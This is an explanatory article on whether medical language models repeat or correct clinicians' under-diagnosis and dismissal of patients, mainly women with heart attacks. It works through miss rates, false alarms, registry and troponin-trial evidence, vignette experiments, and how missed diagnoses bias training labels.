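# Do medical language models reproduce or correct clinicians' dismissal of patients?

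## What it would mean for a model to reproduce or correct dismissal

Dismissal means treating a patient's symptoms as less serious, less believable or more psychological than the facts warrant. Clinicians appear to do this to some groups of patients more than to others, and researchers have studied women most. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that clinicians helped to write. They now answer patients' questions, sort patients by urgency, draft medical notes and suggest diagnoses. In these roles, the models could repeat clinicians' dismissal or catch illness that clinicians overlook.

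Barbara Collura was 58 when climbing the stairs at a concert left her breathless and sweaty. The American Heart Association's news service told her story in *Sent home twice by doctors, she had a heart attack at home* (Loudin, 2025). Over the next two days she had pain in her upper back, left arm and jaw, and then a burning feeling that spread from the center of her chest. Tests at an emergency room showed nothing unusual. She mentioned that her father had survived two heart attacks in his 40s and that her brother had died of one at 44, and the hospital sent her home. The next day a cardiologist reviewed the same tests, put her symptoms down to anxiety and offered a stress test in a few weeks "if it would make you feel better." A day later she went back to the emergency room. She had had a heart attack, and one of her arteries was 99% blocked.

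### Dismissal, under-diagnosis and the record

The cardiologist's conclusion was anxiety. Once a clinician enters a conclusion like that in the chart, it becomes the recorded diagnosis, which may be wrong. The confirmed diagnosis is what a later test, event or expert review showed the patient to have, in this case a heart attack. Under-diagnosis means failing to record a disease that the patient has, or recording it late. Collura's doctors identified her heart attack two days after her first visit, so it was recorded late.

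The US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) defines a diagnostic error as a failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem, or to communicate it to the patient. Its committee set no time limit for "timely" because some diagnoses take months and others have to come within minutes. The report also quotes an older definition, by Graber and colleagues, under which a diagnosis counts as missed, wrong or delayed "as judged from the eventual appreciation of more definitive information." Judging in hindsight can be harsh on clinicians, so Graber and colleagues classify some errors as no-fault, for instance when a disease shows itself in an unusual way.

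A clinician can miss a diagnosis without dismissing the patient. *Medical Gaslighting in Gastroenterology*, a review, distinguishes the two by how the clinician handles uncertainty, which is acceptable when the clinician explains the reasoning, takes the symptoms seriously and plans a reassessment. Collura's first tests were clear. A doctor who told her so and asked her to stay for repeat tests, because of her brother's and father's history, would have missed the heart attack at first without dismissing her. The cardiologist knew that history and still attributed her symptoms to anxiety. But one case cannot show that a man with the same symptoms and history would have fared better.

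Dismissal is also hard to count. Lerch and Stille (2026), in *What do we know about medical invalidation and related concepts?*, reviewed 158 studies of patients who felt that clinicians had ignored, minimized or disbelieved them. Only 40 of the studies defined their central term clearly. Most of this research relies on what patients noticed, and none of the studies assessed whether the clinician intended harm. Missed diagnoses are easier to count if the correct diagnosis is eventually found, and a comparison between clinicians and models has to rely on them.

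### Where language models meet patients

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. The text includes websites, books, journal articles and, for some medical models, hospital notes. Developers then refine the model with people's judgments of its answers. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) start from the worry that the training text carries old disparities in diagnosis and that a model may reproduce or amplify them.

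Patients mostly use these models as chatbots. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. It found that 34% used chatbots for health, 25% used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* gives the January figure as 230 million. US users can now also connect their medical records, so the model can have access to an old recorded diagnosis of anxiety when the patient describes a new pain. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which studies conversations shared by a large opt-in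 panel of US users, found that about one ChatGPT conversation in ten was about health, the most common subject.

Clinicians mostly use the models for paperwork. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians used AI to document visits, charts or billing codes, and 28% used it to summarize charts. 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Software that suggests diagnoses or treatments to clinicians is called decision support. Triage tools, which decide how urgently a patient needs care, can be used by patients or clinicians.

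A miss looks different in each of these places. A triage tool would miss Collura's heart attack by advising an appointment next week, and a decision-support tool by leaving heart attack off its list of likely causes. Note-drafting software may never offer a diagnosis, but it could fail by dropping the brother's death from the note or writing "anxious" where the patient had described pain. Mirror Indy, a local news site, reported that doctors discharged an Indianapolis woman, Alissa Bobbitt, with a suggestion to buy antacids, and that she later needed open-heart surgery. A note in her file read, "The patient looks well and has no cardiac risk factors." A chart summary that accurately repeated that line would pass the reassurance on to the next doctor.

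### Comparing the clinicians' gap with the model's gap

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men go to a cardiac emergency unit, and later tests confirm a heart attack in 100 of the women and 100 of the men. The base rate, which is how common a disease is in a group before anyone considers the symptoms, is 10% for both sexes. Clinicians miss the heart attack in 30 of the 100 women and 20 of the 100 men. The miss rate, which is the share of patients with a disease whom a clinician or model fails to identify, is 30% for women and 20% for men.

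Two subtractions then give the comparison:

- Clinicians' gap = clinicians' miss rate for women − clinicians' miss rate for men
- Model's gap = model's miss rate for women − model's miss rate for men

The clinicians' gap is 10 percentage points. To measure the model's gap, researchers give it the information the clinicians had at the time about the same 2,000 patients and score its answers against the same confirmed diagnoses. Five results are possible.

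| | Women missed, of 100 | Men missed, of 100 | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Model reproduces the gap | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Model amplifies the gap | 28 | 12 | 16 |
| Model reduces the gap | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Model removes the gap | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Model reverses the gap | 15 | 20 | −5 |

The model that amplifies the gap misses slightly fewer women than the clinicians do and far fewer men, so a hospital might reasonably want it. A model can also close the gap without helping anyone. One that missed 30 women and 30 men would have no gap, but it would miss as many women as the clinicians do and ten more men. The two miss rates therefore have to appear next to the gap, because the gap alone doesn't show either one.

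The model and the clinicians need to be compared on the same patients. If the clinicians' figures come from a busy emergency room and the model's from tidy written cases, a smaller gap for the model may only mean that its cases were easier. The comparison also needs confirmed diagnoses. If the medical record were used as the correct answer, the clinicians would have no missed diagnoses, because the record is their own opinion, and a model that spotted the 30 overlooked women would be marked wrong 30 times.

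With only 100 heart attacks in each group, the clinicians' 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so even that gap might be due to chance. Telling a gap of 10 points from a gap of 4 takes many more patients than most tests include.

### Why false alarms belong in the comparison

A rule that sends every patient to the hospital would miss no heart attacks in women or men, so the gap between them would be zero and the rule would look like the best result in the table above. But it would not help identify which 200 of the 2,000 patients are having heart attacks, and the hospital would still have to find them. A rule that sends everyone home would also have a gap of zero, because it would miss every heart attack in both groups.

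The false alarm rate helps show what is wrong with both rules. It is the share of patients without the disease whom a clinician or model flags as having it. If clinicians flag 90 of the 900 women who have no heart attack, and 90 of the 900 men, their false alarm rate is 10% for each sex. The rule that sends everyone in has a false alarm rate of 100%. The rule that sends everyone home has a false alarm rate of zero but a miss rate of 100%.

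Less extreme models are harder to judge. A model might reduce the women's misses from 30 to 20 by flagging women more readily, which raises false alarms among women from 90 to 270. This closes the gap and gets ten more women treated, but it also sends 18 more healthy women for tests for each additional heart attack found. Some doctors would accept that trade-off for a disease this dangerous. A model that found the same ten women with only 90 false alarms would have the same miss rate, but it would be diagnosing women more accurately than the clinicians did.

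Accuracy on a triage test depends on the mix of cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of urgency 89% of the time overall, but half of the 50 written cases needed immediate emergency care, so always answering "go to the emergency room" would have scored 50%. In the imaginary cardiac unit, where one patient in ten has a heart attack, the same answer would score 10%.

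*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared models on respiratory questions and found errors in both directions. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of its responses and too much in 5.3%. Grok 4.1 made both errors more often, at 13.3% and 7.3%. Those percentages cover all responses, including ones about mild complaints. On the high-risk questions alone, which come closer to a true miss rate, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency 8% of the time and Grok 4.1 22%.

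### Unequal results without bias, and equal treatment without correction

Suppose the cardiac unit is the same except that heart attacks are half as common among the women, at 50 in 1,000 against 100 in 1,000 for the men. For both sexes, the clinicians miss one heart attack in five and raise false alarms for 10% of patients without one. They will admit 135 of 1,000 women and 170 of 1,000 men. The lower admission rate for women might look like dismissal, although a woman with a heart attack is exactly as likely to be admitted as a man with one. But if clinicians have been overlooking women's heart attacks for years, a base rate drawn from their records will be too low and will make those misses seem justified.

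A difference in a model's answers calls for the same caution. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues wrote 50 vignettes (short patient cases) in which the patient's sex should not have affected the likely diagnoses. They then asked four models, since superseded, for the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each. At a middle setting for randomness, the two lists contained different diagnoses in 58% to 78% of the pairs, depending on the model. But on their measure of overlap, replacing a blood clot in the lung with a panic attack counts the same as replacing one harmless stomach complaint with another. The overlap also shrank as they raised the randomness, so some of the difference probably comes from chance and would also appear between two runs of the male version.

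Even a real gap in miss rates does not establish dismissal, because the disease might be harder to detect with the available tests in the group with more missed cases.

A model that ignores sex and gives the same answer to the same case every time can still miss a larger share of heart attacks in women than in men. Suppose that 40% of women with heart attacks have no chest pain, compared with 20% of men, and that the model misses half of the heart attacks without chest pain and a tenth of those with it. It will miss 26% of the heart attacks in women and 18% of those in men. A swap test, which gives a model the same case twice and changes only a trait such as sex, would not detect this difference.

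A model that gives equally poor advice to women and men does not correct dismissal. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 vignettes under 16 sets of conditions, for 960 responses in all. The patient's sex and race had no significant effect on the advice, though the margins of error were wide enough to hide differences that would matter to patients. The tool also rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. For some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency room.

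The same researchers also added relatives or friends who played the symptoms down. In borderline cases, this raised the odds of a changed recommendation nearly 12 times, and most of the changes were toward less urgent care. The tool may well react the same way for women and men, but if families play down women's symptoms more often than men's, it will still send more women home.

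## Evidence that clinicians miss or dismiss illness more in some groups

To judge whether a model narrows or widens the gap between groups in how often clinicians miss illness, researchers first have to measure that gap and work out how much of it comes from dismissal. Hospital registers cover millions of patients but hold only recorded diagnoses, so they omit disease that doctors never noticed. Researchers can measure missed illness more directly by following patients whose first diagnosis later proved wrong, because they can compare it with the confirmed one. They can also run experiments that show clinicians a man and a woman with the same complaint, although the patients are invented.

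### Age at first diagnosis

*Population-wide analysis of differences in disease progression patterns in men and women* (Westergaard, Moseley and colleagues, 2019) covers 21 years of hospital admissions for the whole Danish population, 6.9 million people. It compares the average ages at which women and men first received each of 1,369 diagnoses in a hospital. The ages differed for nearly 1,000 diagnoses, and women were older for most of those. The exceptions were tumors, diseases of the blood and immune system, and diseases of the urinary and reproductive organs.

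Later diagnosis in women, as in these figures, may not mean that doctors took longer to recognize their disease. A patient's age at diagnosis depends on when the disease begins, how long the patient takes to see a doctor, and how long the doctor takes to recognize and record the disease. Dismissal mostly affects the last of these. A disease that starts later in women would produce the same figures as a disease that doctors overlook in women. The Danish register also covers only hospitals, so a disease that a family doctor has treated for ten years enters the register only when a hospital first records it.

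Women also live longer than men, and this alone raises their average age at diagnosis. For example, suppose a town has 1,000 men and 1,000 women aged 65, and 400 men and 700 women aged 85. In one year, 1% of the younger people and 2% of the older people develop a disease, regardless of sex, and doctors diagnose every case immediately. The men have 10 cases at 65 and 8 at 85, with an average age of about 74. The women have 10 and 14, with an average of about 77. The women are almost three years older at diagnosis, even though no diagnosis was delayed. Westergaard and colleagues adjusted for age when they compared how common each disease was, but not when they compared men's and women's average ages at diagnosis.

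The measure can also understate dismissal. A woman whose doctors never find her disease has no age at diagnosis, so the average leaves out the worst cases.

The Danish team also looked at the order in which patients' conditions were diagnosed. Among patients with both chronic heart disease from narrowed arteries and paroxysmal tachycardia, a racing heartbeat that comes in bursts, the hospital had recorded the artery disease first in 59% of the men but only 45% of the women. Westergaard and colleagues say that doctors may have been slower to examine women's arteries, or that the illness may develop in a different order in women. Their records don't show which explanation is right.

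In *Unsupervised characterization of 100,272 EHR patients identifies high-risk groups and comorbidities*, Xian, Smoller and colleagues (2026) compared the ages at which women and men in a US research network were first diagnosed. After adjustment for the number of hospital visits and the age at the first one, 204 conditions showed a clear difference, and women were diagnosed later than men in 140 of them. Before the adjustment, the women, who made up 54% of participants, had been diagnosed younger than the men in almost every category of disease. But they had also made more hospital visits, about 100 on average against 86 for men, and had started younger. More visits give doctors more chances to find something, an effect known as surveillance bias.

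Xian and colleagues interpret this as agreeing with the Danish result. But adjusting for the number of visits is open to question, because that number may depend on how doctors treat women. If women go to the hospital more often for pregnancy or check-ups, the adjustment makes the comparison fairer. If some of them return because earlier doctors sent them home without an answer, their extra visits are partly a result of the delay, and the adjustment hides some of that delay.

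A later age at diagnosis does not by itself show that doctors dismiss patients from an ethnic group. In *A chronological map of 308 physical and mental health conditions*, Kuan, Denaxas and colleagues (2019) studied 3.9 million National Health Service patients in England. White patients had a later median age at first diagnosis than Black or South Asian patients for 258 of the 308 conditions. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the median age was 66 for white patients, 29 for South Asian patients and 26 for Black patients. If later diagnosis were a sign of dismissal, these figures would mean that English doctors dismiss white patients for most conditions.

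The patients' ages are a more likely explanation. About 6% of the white patients were 80 or older, compared with fewer than 1% of the Black and South Asian patients, so those two groups could not have many cases among old people. Kuan and colleagues found no significant differences between the ethnic groups in how common acute infections were among people of the same age. They add that genetic predisposition, income and beliefs about health may also contribute.

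The sex differences in the English records are also hard to interpret. The median age at a first recorded wrist fracture was 15 for males and 54 for females. Boys take more physical risks and older women have thinner bones, so this 39-year gap is not evidence that doctors disbelieve women. For hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, the median was 53 for men and 65 for women. Dismissal could explain much of that 12-year gap or none of it. Women were diagnosed with iron-deficiency anemia earlier than men, at a median age of 45 compared with 66.

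### Heart attacks that doctors first called something else

Doctors have long attributed women's chest pain to nerves. BBC Science Focus' *The 5 biggest women's health myths that need to end* (2025) describes a lecture William Osler gave to medical students more than 120 years ago about patients with agonizing pain around the heart. Osler considered this pain in men typical of angina, which comes from narrowed arteries, but women with the same pain were usually diagnosed with "pseudo-angina." One of the case reports described a 22-year-old as "a high-strung, nervous girl." Osler reassured the students that such patients do not die, but he had no blood test to show which of them had heart disease.

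Britain's national heart attack register records patients' first and final diagnoses. *Impact of initial hospital diagnosis on mortality for acute myocardial infarction* (Wu, Gale and Hall, 2018) used it to study 564,412 patients who left hospitals in England and Wales with a final diagnosis of heart attack between 2004 and 2013. The first diagnosis had been different for 168,534 of them (29.9%).

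The University of Leeds' *Heart attacks in women more likely to be missed*, an account of the same research, reports that women were 50% more likely than men to get a wrong first diagnosis. The difference was 59% for heart attacks in which an artery is completely blocked and 41% for the more common kind, with a partial blockage. These percentages compare odds, which exaggerate a difference in risk when the outcome is common. If 27 of every 100 men had a wrong first diagnosis, 50% higher odds would mean that about 36 of every 100 women did, which is a third more.

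The 29.9% includes patients whose doctors recognized a heart attack but named the wrong type, and patients whose doctors wrote "chest pain of uncertain cause," so it is not a miss rate either. Doctors first gave some other diagnosis to 3.3% of patients with a complete blockage and 17.9% of those with a partial one, or about one in eight of everyone in the study.

The patients first given another diagnosis died sooner than those diagnosed correctly from the start. After adjustment for other factors, their time to death was about 21% shorter if the artery was completely blocked and 14% shorter if it was partly blocked. But patients first diagnosed with chest pain of uncertain cause lived about as long as those with the correct diagnosis. This may be because doctors who admit to being unsure keep looking. The review of medical gaslighting in gastroenterology similarly distinguished honest uncertainty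 from dismissal. Alternatively, the patients with other diagnoses may have had more confusing symptoms or been sicker to begin with, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for this.

According to the University of Leeds, a wrong first diagnosis raised the risk of death within 30 days by about 70% for both men and women. Women were at a disadvantage because they were wrongly diagnosed at first more often.

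The register also leaves out patients whose heart attack nobody recognized, such as a woman whom a hospital sent home with antacids and who died there or recovered without learning what had happened. If this happens to more women than men, the true gap is wider than the register suggests. And because everyone in the study had a heart attack, it cannot be used to calculate a false alarm rate. Doctors who are slower to suspect heart attacks in women may also send fewer healthy women for needless tests, but the register would show only the slower diagnosis.

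Other definitions produce much smaller numbers. *Challenges and Burdens in the Coronary Artery Disease Care Pathway*, a review, cites earlier research in which doctors misdiagnosed acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and the unstable angina that can precede them) in 5% of women and 3% of men. The relative difference is similar to the one from Leeds, but the gap is only 2 percentage points. A comparison between clinicians and a model could easily be misleading if it used one definition for the clinicians and the other for the model.

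### A blood test that missed women's heart injuries

Some of these missed diagnoses began with a laboratory test. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood, and doctors diagnose heart attacks partly from its level. The usual cutoff is the level that 99% of healthy people fall below, which is about twice as high for men as for women. If a hospital uses one cutoff for everybody, a woman with heart damage can get a normal result.

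Shah, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) studied 1,126 patients with suspected heart attacks at a British cardiac center in *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*. Their results suggested that a more sensitive troponin test with separate thresholds for men and women might double the number of women diagnosed. Many of the same researchers then ran a trial of 48,282 patients, 47% of them women, in ten Scottish hospitals. Lee, Ferry and colleagues (2019) reported the trial's results for each sex in *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*.

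Throughout the trial, laboratories ran both the old and the new test on every patient. At first, doctors saw only the old test's result, which had a single threshold for both sexes of 40 or 50 nanograms per liter, depending on the hospital. Each hospital then switched, early or late by random assignment, and its doctors saw only the new test's result. The new thresholds were 16 nanograms per liter for women and 34 for men.

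Every patient had both tests. The old test found heart injury in 3,521 women and the new one in 4,991. Among men, the counts were 5,068 and 5,369. If the new test is right, the old one missed 29% of the women with heart injury and 6% of the men.

A panel of physicians reviewed the cases because heart injury is a broader category than heart attack. The old test had missed 401 of 2,010 women (20%) and 114 of 3,018 men (4%) with the classic heart attack, in which a clot forms in a diseased artery. This gap could exist without any doctor disbelieving a patient, because a doctor who trusted the test could have sent these women home in good faith. A language model given the same result and threshold could have recommended sending them home for the same reason.

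The patients' outcomes suggest that the new test was finding real illness, and not just flagging more women because its threshold for them was lower. Within a year, 13% of the newly identified women and 14% of the newly identified men had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 2% to 3% of the patients with no heart injury.

The separate thresholds explain only part of the increase in diagnoses. Some of the newly identified women had levels above 26, which would be the threshold if hospitals used the new test with one limit for both sexes, so the more sensitive test would have identified them anyway. Lee and colleagues did not directly compare separate thresholds with a shared one. A Canadian trial called CODE-MI set out to do so, and its registry entry on Veeva describes a nationwide randomized test of whether female thresholds improve women's diagnosis, treatment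 and prognosis.

Cardiologists' 2018 definition of a heart attack already recommended separate thresholds for women and men, but most health systems were still using a single one when Lee and colleagues published. Four heart societies released a new version in August 2026 that again supports separate thresholds. L. Kristen Newby, one of the document's leaders, says in the American College of Cardiology's *Global CV Societies Release Updated Universal Definition of MI* (2026) that the purpose is to avoid "systematic bias and underdiagnosis in female patients." Counts of heart attacks that hospitals confirmed under a single threshold will therefore miss some women, even where a panel of experts has checked every chart.

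### Treatment once doctors have the diagnosis

Women still did not receive the same treatment as men after detection improved. The table shows the percentage of patients with a classic heart attack who received each treatment before and after the hospitals in the Scottish trial switched tests.

| Treatment | Women, before | Men, before | Gap, in points | Women, after | Men, after | Gap, in points |
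|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angiography (X-ray of the heart's arteries) | 43 | 66 | 23 | 53 | 73 | 20 |
| Stent or bypass | 26 | 48 | 22 | 35 | 57 | 22 |
| Two drugs against clotting | 48 | 61 | 13 | 54 | 67 | 13 |
| Statin | 24 | 37 | 13 | 31 | 41 | 10 |
| Beta-blocker | 26 | 42 | 16 | 33 | 42 | 9 |

Treatment became more common for both sexes, but the gap between men and women in stents and bypasses did not change. Only the gap in beta-blockers, which slow the heart, shrank by much. Before the switch, 18% of all women with heart injury had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year, compared with 17% after it. For men, the figure fell from 18% to 15%. Both changes could have been due to chance.

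Lee and colleagues considered several explanations for the treatment gap. Women with heart injury were on average seven years older than the men, but the gap also appeared among patients younger than 73. More of the women had injuries with causes other than poor blood flow to the heart, which these treatments may not help, but that cannot explain a gap among patients with classic heart attacks.

The treatments may also work less well in women. Men who had a stent or bypass had about half the odds of a further heart attack or cardiovascular death compared with untreated men. For women, the odds were only 10% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Some observational research suggests that women's heart attacks more often come from eroded or torn arteries or from disease in the smallest vessels, which might give cardiologists a sound reason to use these treatments less often in women.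 But doctors chose whom to treat, so the treated and untreated patients differed in other ways, and the comparison may understate how much women benefit.

Dismissal by clinicians remains a possible explanation. In the University of Edinburgh's *The heart attack gender gap*, Ken Lee, who led the research, says that unconscious bias may affect how clinicians interpret test results and patients' histories. The article also gives a reason unrelated to clinicians, which is that women are less likely than men to recognize the symptoms of a heart attack and may be slower to seek help.

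Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may have under-diagnosed classic heart attacks in women because fewer women had angiography, which helps physicians tell a classic heart attack from other kinds of heart injury. Across the trial, 43% of men with heart injury had angiography, compared with 22% of women. The panel's independent experts could correct a doctor's reasoning from the chart, but they had no results for tests the doctor hadn't ordered.

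The University of Aberdeen's *Women in Scotland do not receive equal treatment to men* describes a larger study of Scottish records, covering 15,776 women and 31,287 men admitted to hospital with heart attacks between 2010 and 2016. Women were less likely to receive the recommended treatment in the hospital or preventive drugs over roughly the next eight years. The researchers suggest that the differences were larger in poorer areas. Yet the women had a lower long-term death rate than the men, though their advantage in life expectancy was smaller than in the general population. Comparing deaths alone would have made the men's care look worse.

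### Null results and results that run against men

*Sex Differences in the In-Hospital Mortality of Patients with Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that, among 13,270 heart attack patients at 36 German hospitals, 8.5% of the women and 7.1% of the men died in the hospital. The women were almost seven years older on average. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the women's odds of dying were 11% lower than the men's, but the margin of error included no difference. This is evidence against a large gap in the care of recognized heart attacks. The study can't show whether heart attacks were missed more often in women, because every patient had a heart attack as the main recorded diagnosis.

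In *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders*, Veenhuizen and O’Malley (2026) tried to survey medicine as a whole. They collected 41 papers from 2018 to 2023 that compared the care of real male and female patients. Of the 38 that relied only on past medical records, 33 found a significant difference in treatment. Of the 29 that adjusted for several factors at once, 25 still did.

Those proportions are weaker evidence of dismissal than they seem. They count any significant difference, including one in which men fared worse. Veenhuizen and O'Malley searched for terms such as "sexism," "gender bias" and "sex disparities," which researchers who found that women and men received the same care would have had less reason to use. Fifteen of the 41 papers were on cardiology, three on emergency medicine and one on primary care. Thirteen of the 38 papers did not describe the patients'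 other illnesses, which often determine whether a treatment is safe. Seventeen did not report ethnicity, so they cannot show whether the gap is wider for women from minority groups.

The individual findings are mixed, but many fit the idea that clinicians take women's complaints less seriously. Ambulance crews were less likely to give women opioids for pain. In Sweden, women with heart attacks waited longer between their first symptoms and the diagnostic electrocardiogram. Women with a narrowed spinal canal had to try more alternatives before surgery. In the same review, papers on diabetes care found no difference between adult men and women, and neither did a large study of clot-dissolving treatment for stroke. Women with dementia were more likely than men to receive treatment. A Chilean study of waiting times for 16 conditions found that women waited longer for five and men for two, with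 no significant difference for the other nine.

Some of the differences arose outside the clinic or came from patients' own choices. Bystanders were less likely to use a defibrillator on a woman in cardiac arrest than on a man. Doctors referred men with Parkinson's disease more often than women for deep brain stimulation, which uses an implant to ease symptoms. After referral, men and women were about equally likely to have the operation, but women who did not have it were more likely than men to have chosen not to. An average treatment rate would combine doctors' referrals with patients' decisions.

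According to one paper in the review, men were less likely than women to be diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Doctors may be missing the disorder in men or overdiagnosing it in women, or the disorder may be less common in men. Without a reliable second opinion on each patient, the records are consistent with all three explanations.

Doctors probably overlook men in at least one common disease. Westergaard and colleagues cite earlier research indicating that doctors under-diagnose osteoporosis, a thinning of the bones, in men, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease, in women. The Danish records contain a hint of the gap in men. Women tended to be diagnosed with osteoporosis without a fracture before osteoporosis with a fracture, as expected if doctors find the thinning early. In men, neither order was more common. Perhaps doctors often discover a man's osteoporosis only when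 a bone breaks, although the researchers did not test that explanation. If so, a model that learned to suspect osteoporosis mainly in women would repeat a gap that harms men.

### Experiments with invented patients

Unlike medical records, an experiment with vignettes can show what a doctor would have done if the same patient had been of the other sex, as long as the two versions match in every other respect. An invented patient has no unrecorded illness, did not wait a day before calling for help and has no treatment preferences, so most of the rival explanations for the Scottish and English figures do not apply. Veenhuizen and O'Malley excluded simulated patients, so the 41 papers they reviewed contain no such experiments.

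In *Females at a Clear Disadvantage with Postoperative Myocardial Infarction Symptoms*, researchers gave surgeons a written case about a male or female patient having a heart attack after an operation. The surgeons had to imagine that nurses had woken them during a night shift, and were first asked what went through their minds. Each later question added symptoms and pointed more directly to a heart attack.

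At the first question, 75 of 135 surgeons (56%) mentioned a heart attack for the man, compared with 16 of 50 (32%) for the woman. Over the whole survey, 45% named heart attack as their first diagnosis for the man and 22% for the woman. By the last question, 86% had named a heart attack for the man and 80% for the woman, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The surgeons thus differed mainly in how soon they thought of a heart attack. This matters on a real ward, where a surgeon answering a call at night does not get a series of increasingly helpful questions. If a heart attack does not come to mind during the call, the surgeon may not order the electrocardiogram or troponin test that would reveal it. Barbara Collura's cardiologist was in a similar position.

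The samples are small, particularly for the female patient. The 24-point gap at the first question has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from just under 10 points to nearly 40. The final 5-point gap has a margin of about 13 points, so the lack of a significant difference at the end does not show that the gap closed. It could still have been well over 10 points.

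An early gap may also reflect how common the illness is in each group rather than dismissal. Heart attacks are more common in men than in women at most ages, and a surgeon who knows this may reasonably suspect one sooner in a man. To find out whether surgeons were following this base rate or discounting a woman's symptoms, researchers would have to tell them how likely a heart attack was in each patient, or choose a condition equally common in both sexes. They would also need some patients with similar symptoms but no heart attack, to compare the surgeons' false alarms for men and women.

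## How missed diagnoses get into a model's training data

If a woman is having a heart attack and her surgeon never considers it, her chart will give some other explanation for her symptoms. Charts like hers may later become training data. A model trained to predict the contents of charts will learn from hers that a woman with these symptoms did not have a heart attack.

### From a missed patient to a lower risk score

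Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women see doctors about the same symptoms, and 200 people in each group have the disease that causes them. Doctors find it in 160 of the men and 120 of the women. The other 120 ill patients enter the records as people without the disease. Ignoring false alarms, the rate of disease in the records is:

- Recorded rate = true rate × share of ill patients whom clinicians catch
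- Men: 20% × 80% = 16%
- Women: 20% × 60% = 12%

Because everyone has the same symptoms, a model that predicts these records perfectly will give every man a risk of 16% and every woman a risk of 12%. If a hospital refers everyone above 14% to a specialist, it will refer all 1,000 men and none of the women. The doctors missed 20% of the ill men and 40% of the ill women, but the hospital will now miss none of the ill men and all of the ill women, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 100.

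The usual accuracy check would not reveal the problem. Developers normally set some charts aside and compare the model's predictions with them. Here the model predicts 16% for men and 12% for women, which matches the rates in the charts. A model that predicted the true risk of 20% for everyone would look worse, because it would seem to overestimate men's risk by 4 percentage points and women's by 8.

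Real patients' symptoms vary, which makes the effect less extreme. If doctors diagnose 80% of ill men and 60% of ill women at every level of risk, the model will estimate a man's risk at 80% of its true value and a woman's at 60%. With the 14% cutoff, the hospital will refer a man once his true risk passes 17.5%, but a woman only once hers passes about 23%.

Hiding the patient's sex from the model would give everyone in the first example a risk of 14%. That closes the gap, but 14% is still too low for both groups. Such traits are also hard to hide in text. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which models could work out patients' race from clinical notes that no longer mentioned it.

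This problem is called label bias. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) illustrates it with a model trained to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes. People who rarely see a doctor are less likely to be diagnosed, so the model can predict diagnoses accurately and still underestimate how many of these people have diabetes. Giving the model each patient's race and ethnicity did not fix its errors.

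Diagnoses aren't labeled in a language model's training text, but the model learns to predict the next word, and in a clinical note the symptoms usually come before the diagnosis. If notes about breathless women continue with "anxiety" more often than notes about breathless men, the model will learn that difference. It also learns from textbooks and articles, some of which explain that doctors miss heart attacks in women, and these may shift its answers in the opposite direction. The arithmetic therefore shows which way charts bias a model, but not how biased a finished chatbot will be.

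### Measuring the effect with blood tests

Researchers can see what medical records leave out only if patients were tested whether or not a doctor suspected anything. UK Biobank, a large research project, tested the blood of every volunteer who joined between 2006 and 2010. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared those results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. They then trained two versions of the same kind of model, which was not a language model, one on recorded diagnoses and the other on the blood tests. Each version chose which 10% of the people without a diagnosis should be tested.

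| Condition | Abnormal result but no record of the condition | Share of those people recorded within five years | Shortfall in cases found by the model trained on records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 81% | 26% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 55% | 23% |
| Anemia | 62% | 31% | 29% |

For anemia, the model trained on blood tests needed 11 tests to find one case, and the model trained on records needed 15. Choosing people at random would have taken 33 tests.

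Jeong and colleagues also trained a model to predict who would receive a diagnosis in the next five years. Of the four versions they compared for anemia, this one was the best at predicting later diagnoses and the worst at identifying people who already had abnormal blood. A developer who checked the models only against later diagnoses would have chosen the worst one for finding overlooked patients.

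The records-trained model sometimes overlooked patients a reader might not expect. It found 12% of the undiagnosed men with abnormal results for anemia, compared with 23% for the model trained on blood tests. Doctors recorded anemia sooner in the poorest participants and in non-white participants than in others, and Jeong and colleagues could not explain why. They found no significant difference between women and men in how soon doctors recorded diabetes or kidney disease.

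For diabetes, the model trained on records found 32% of the undiagnosed non-white participants with abnormal results, and the model trained on blood tests found 89%. But the second model did so by selecting 74% of all undiagnosed non-white participants for testing, and only about 3% of those selected had an abnormal result. Some of the difference may also come from the blood test, which can give higher results in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar.

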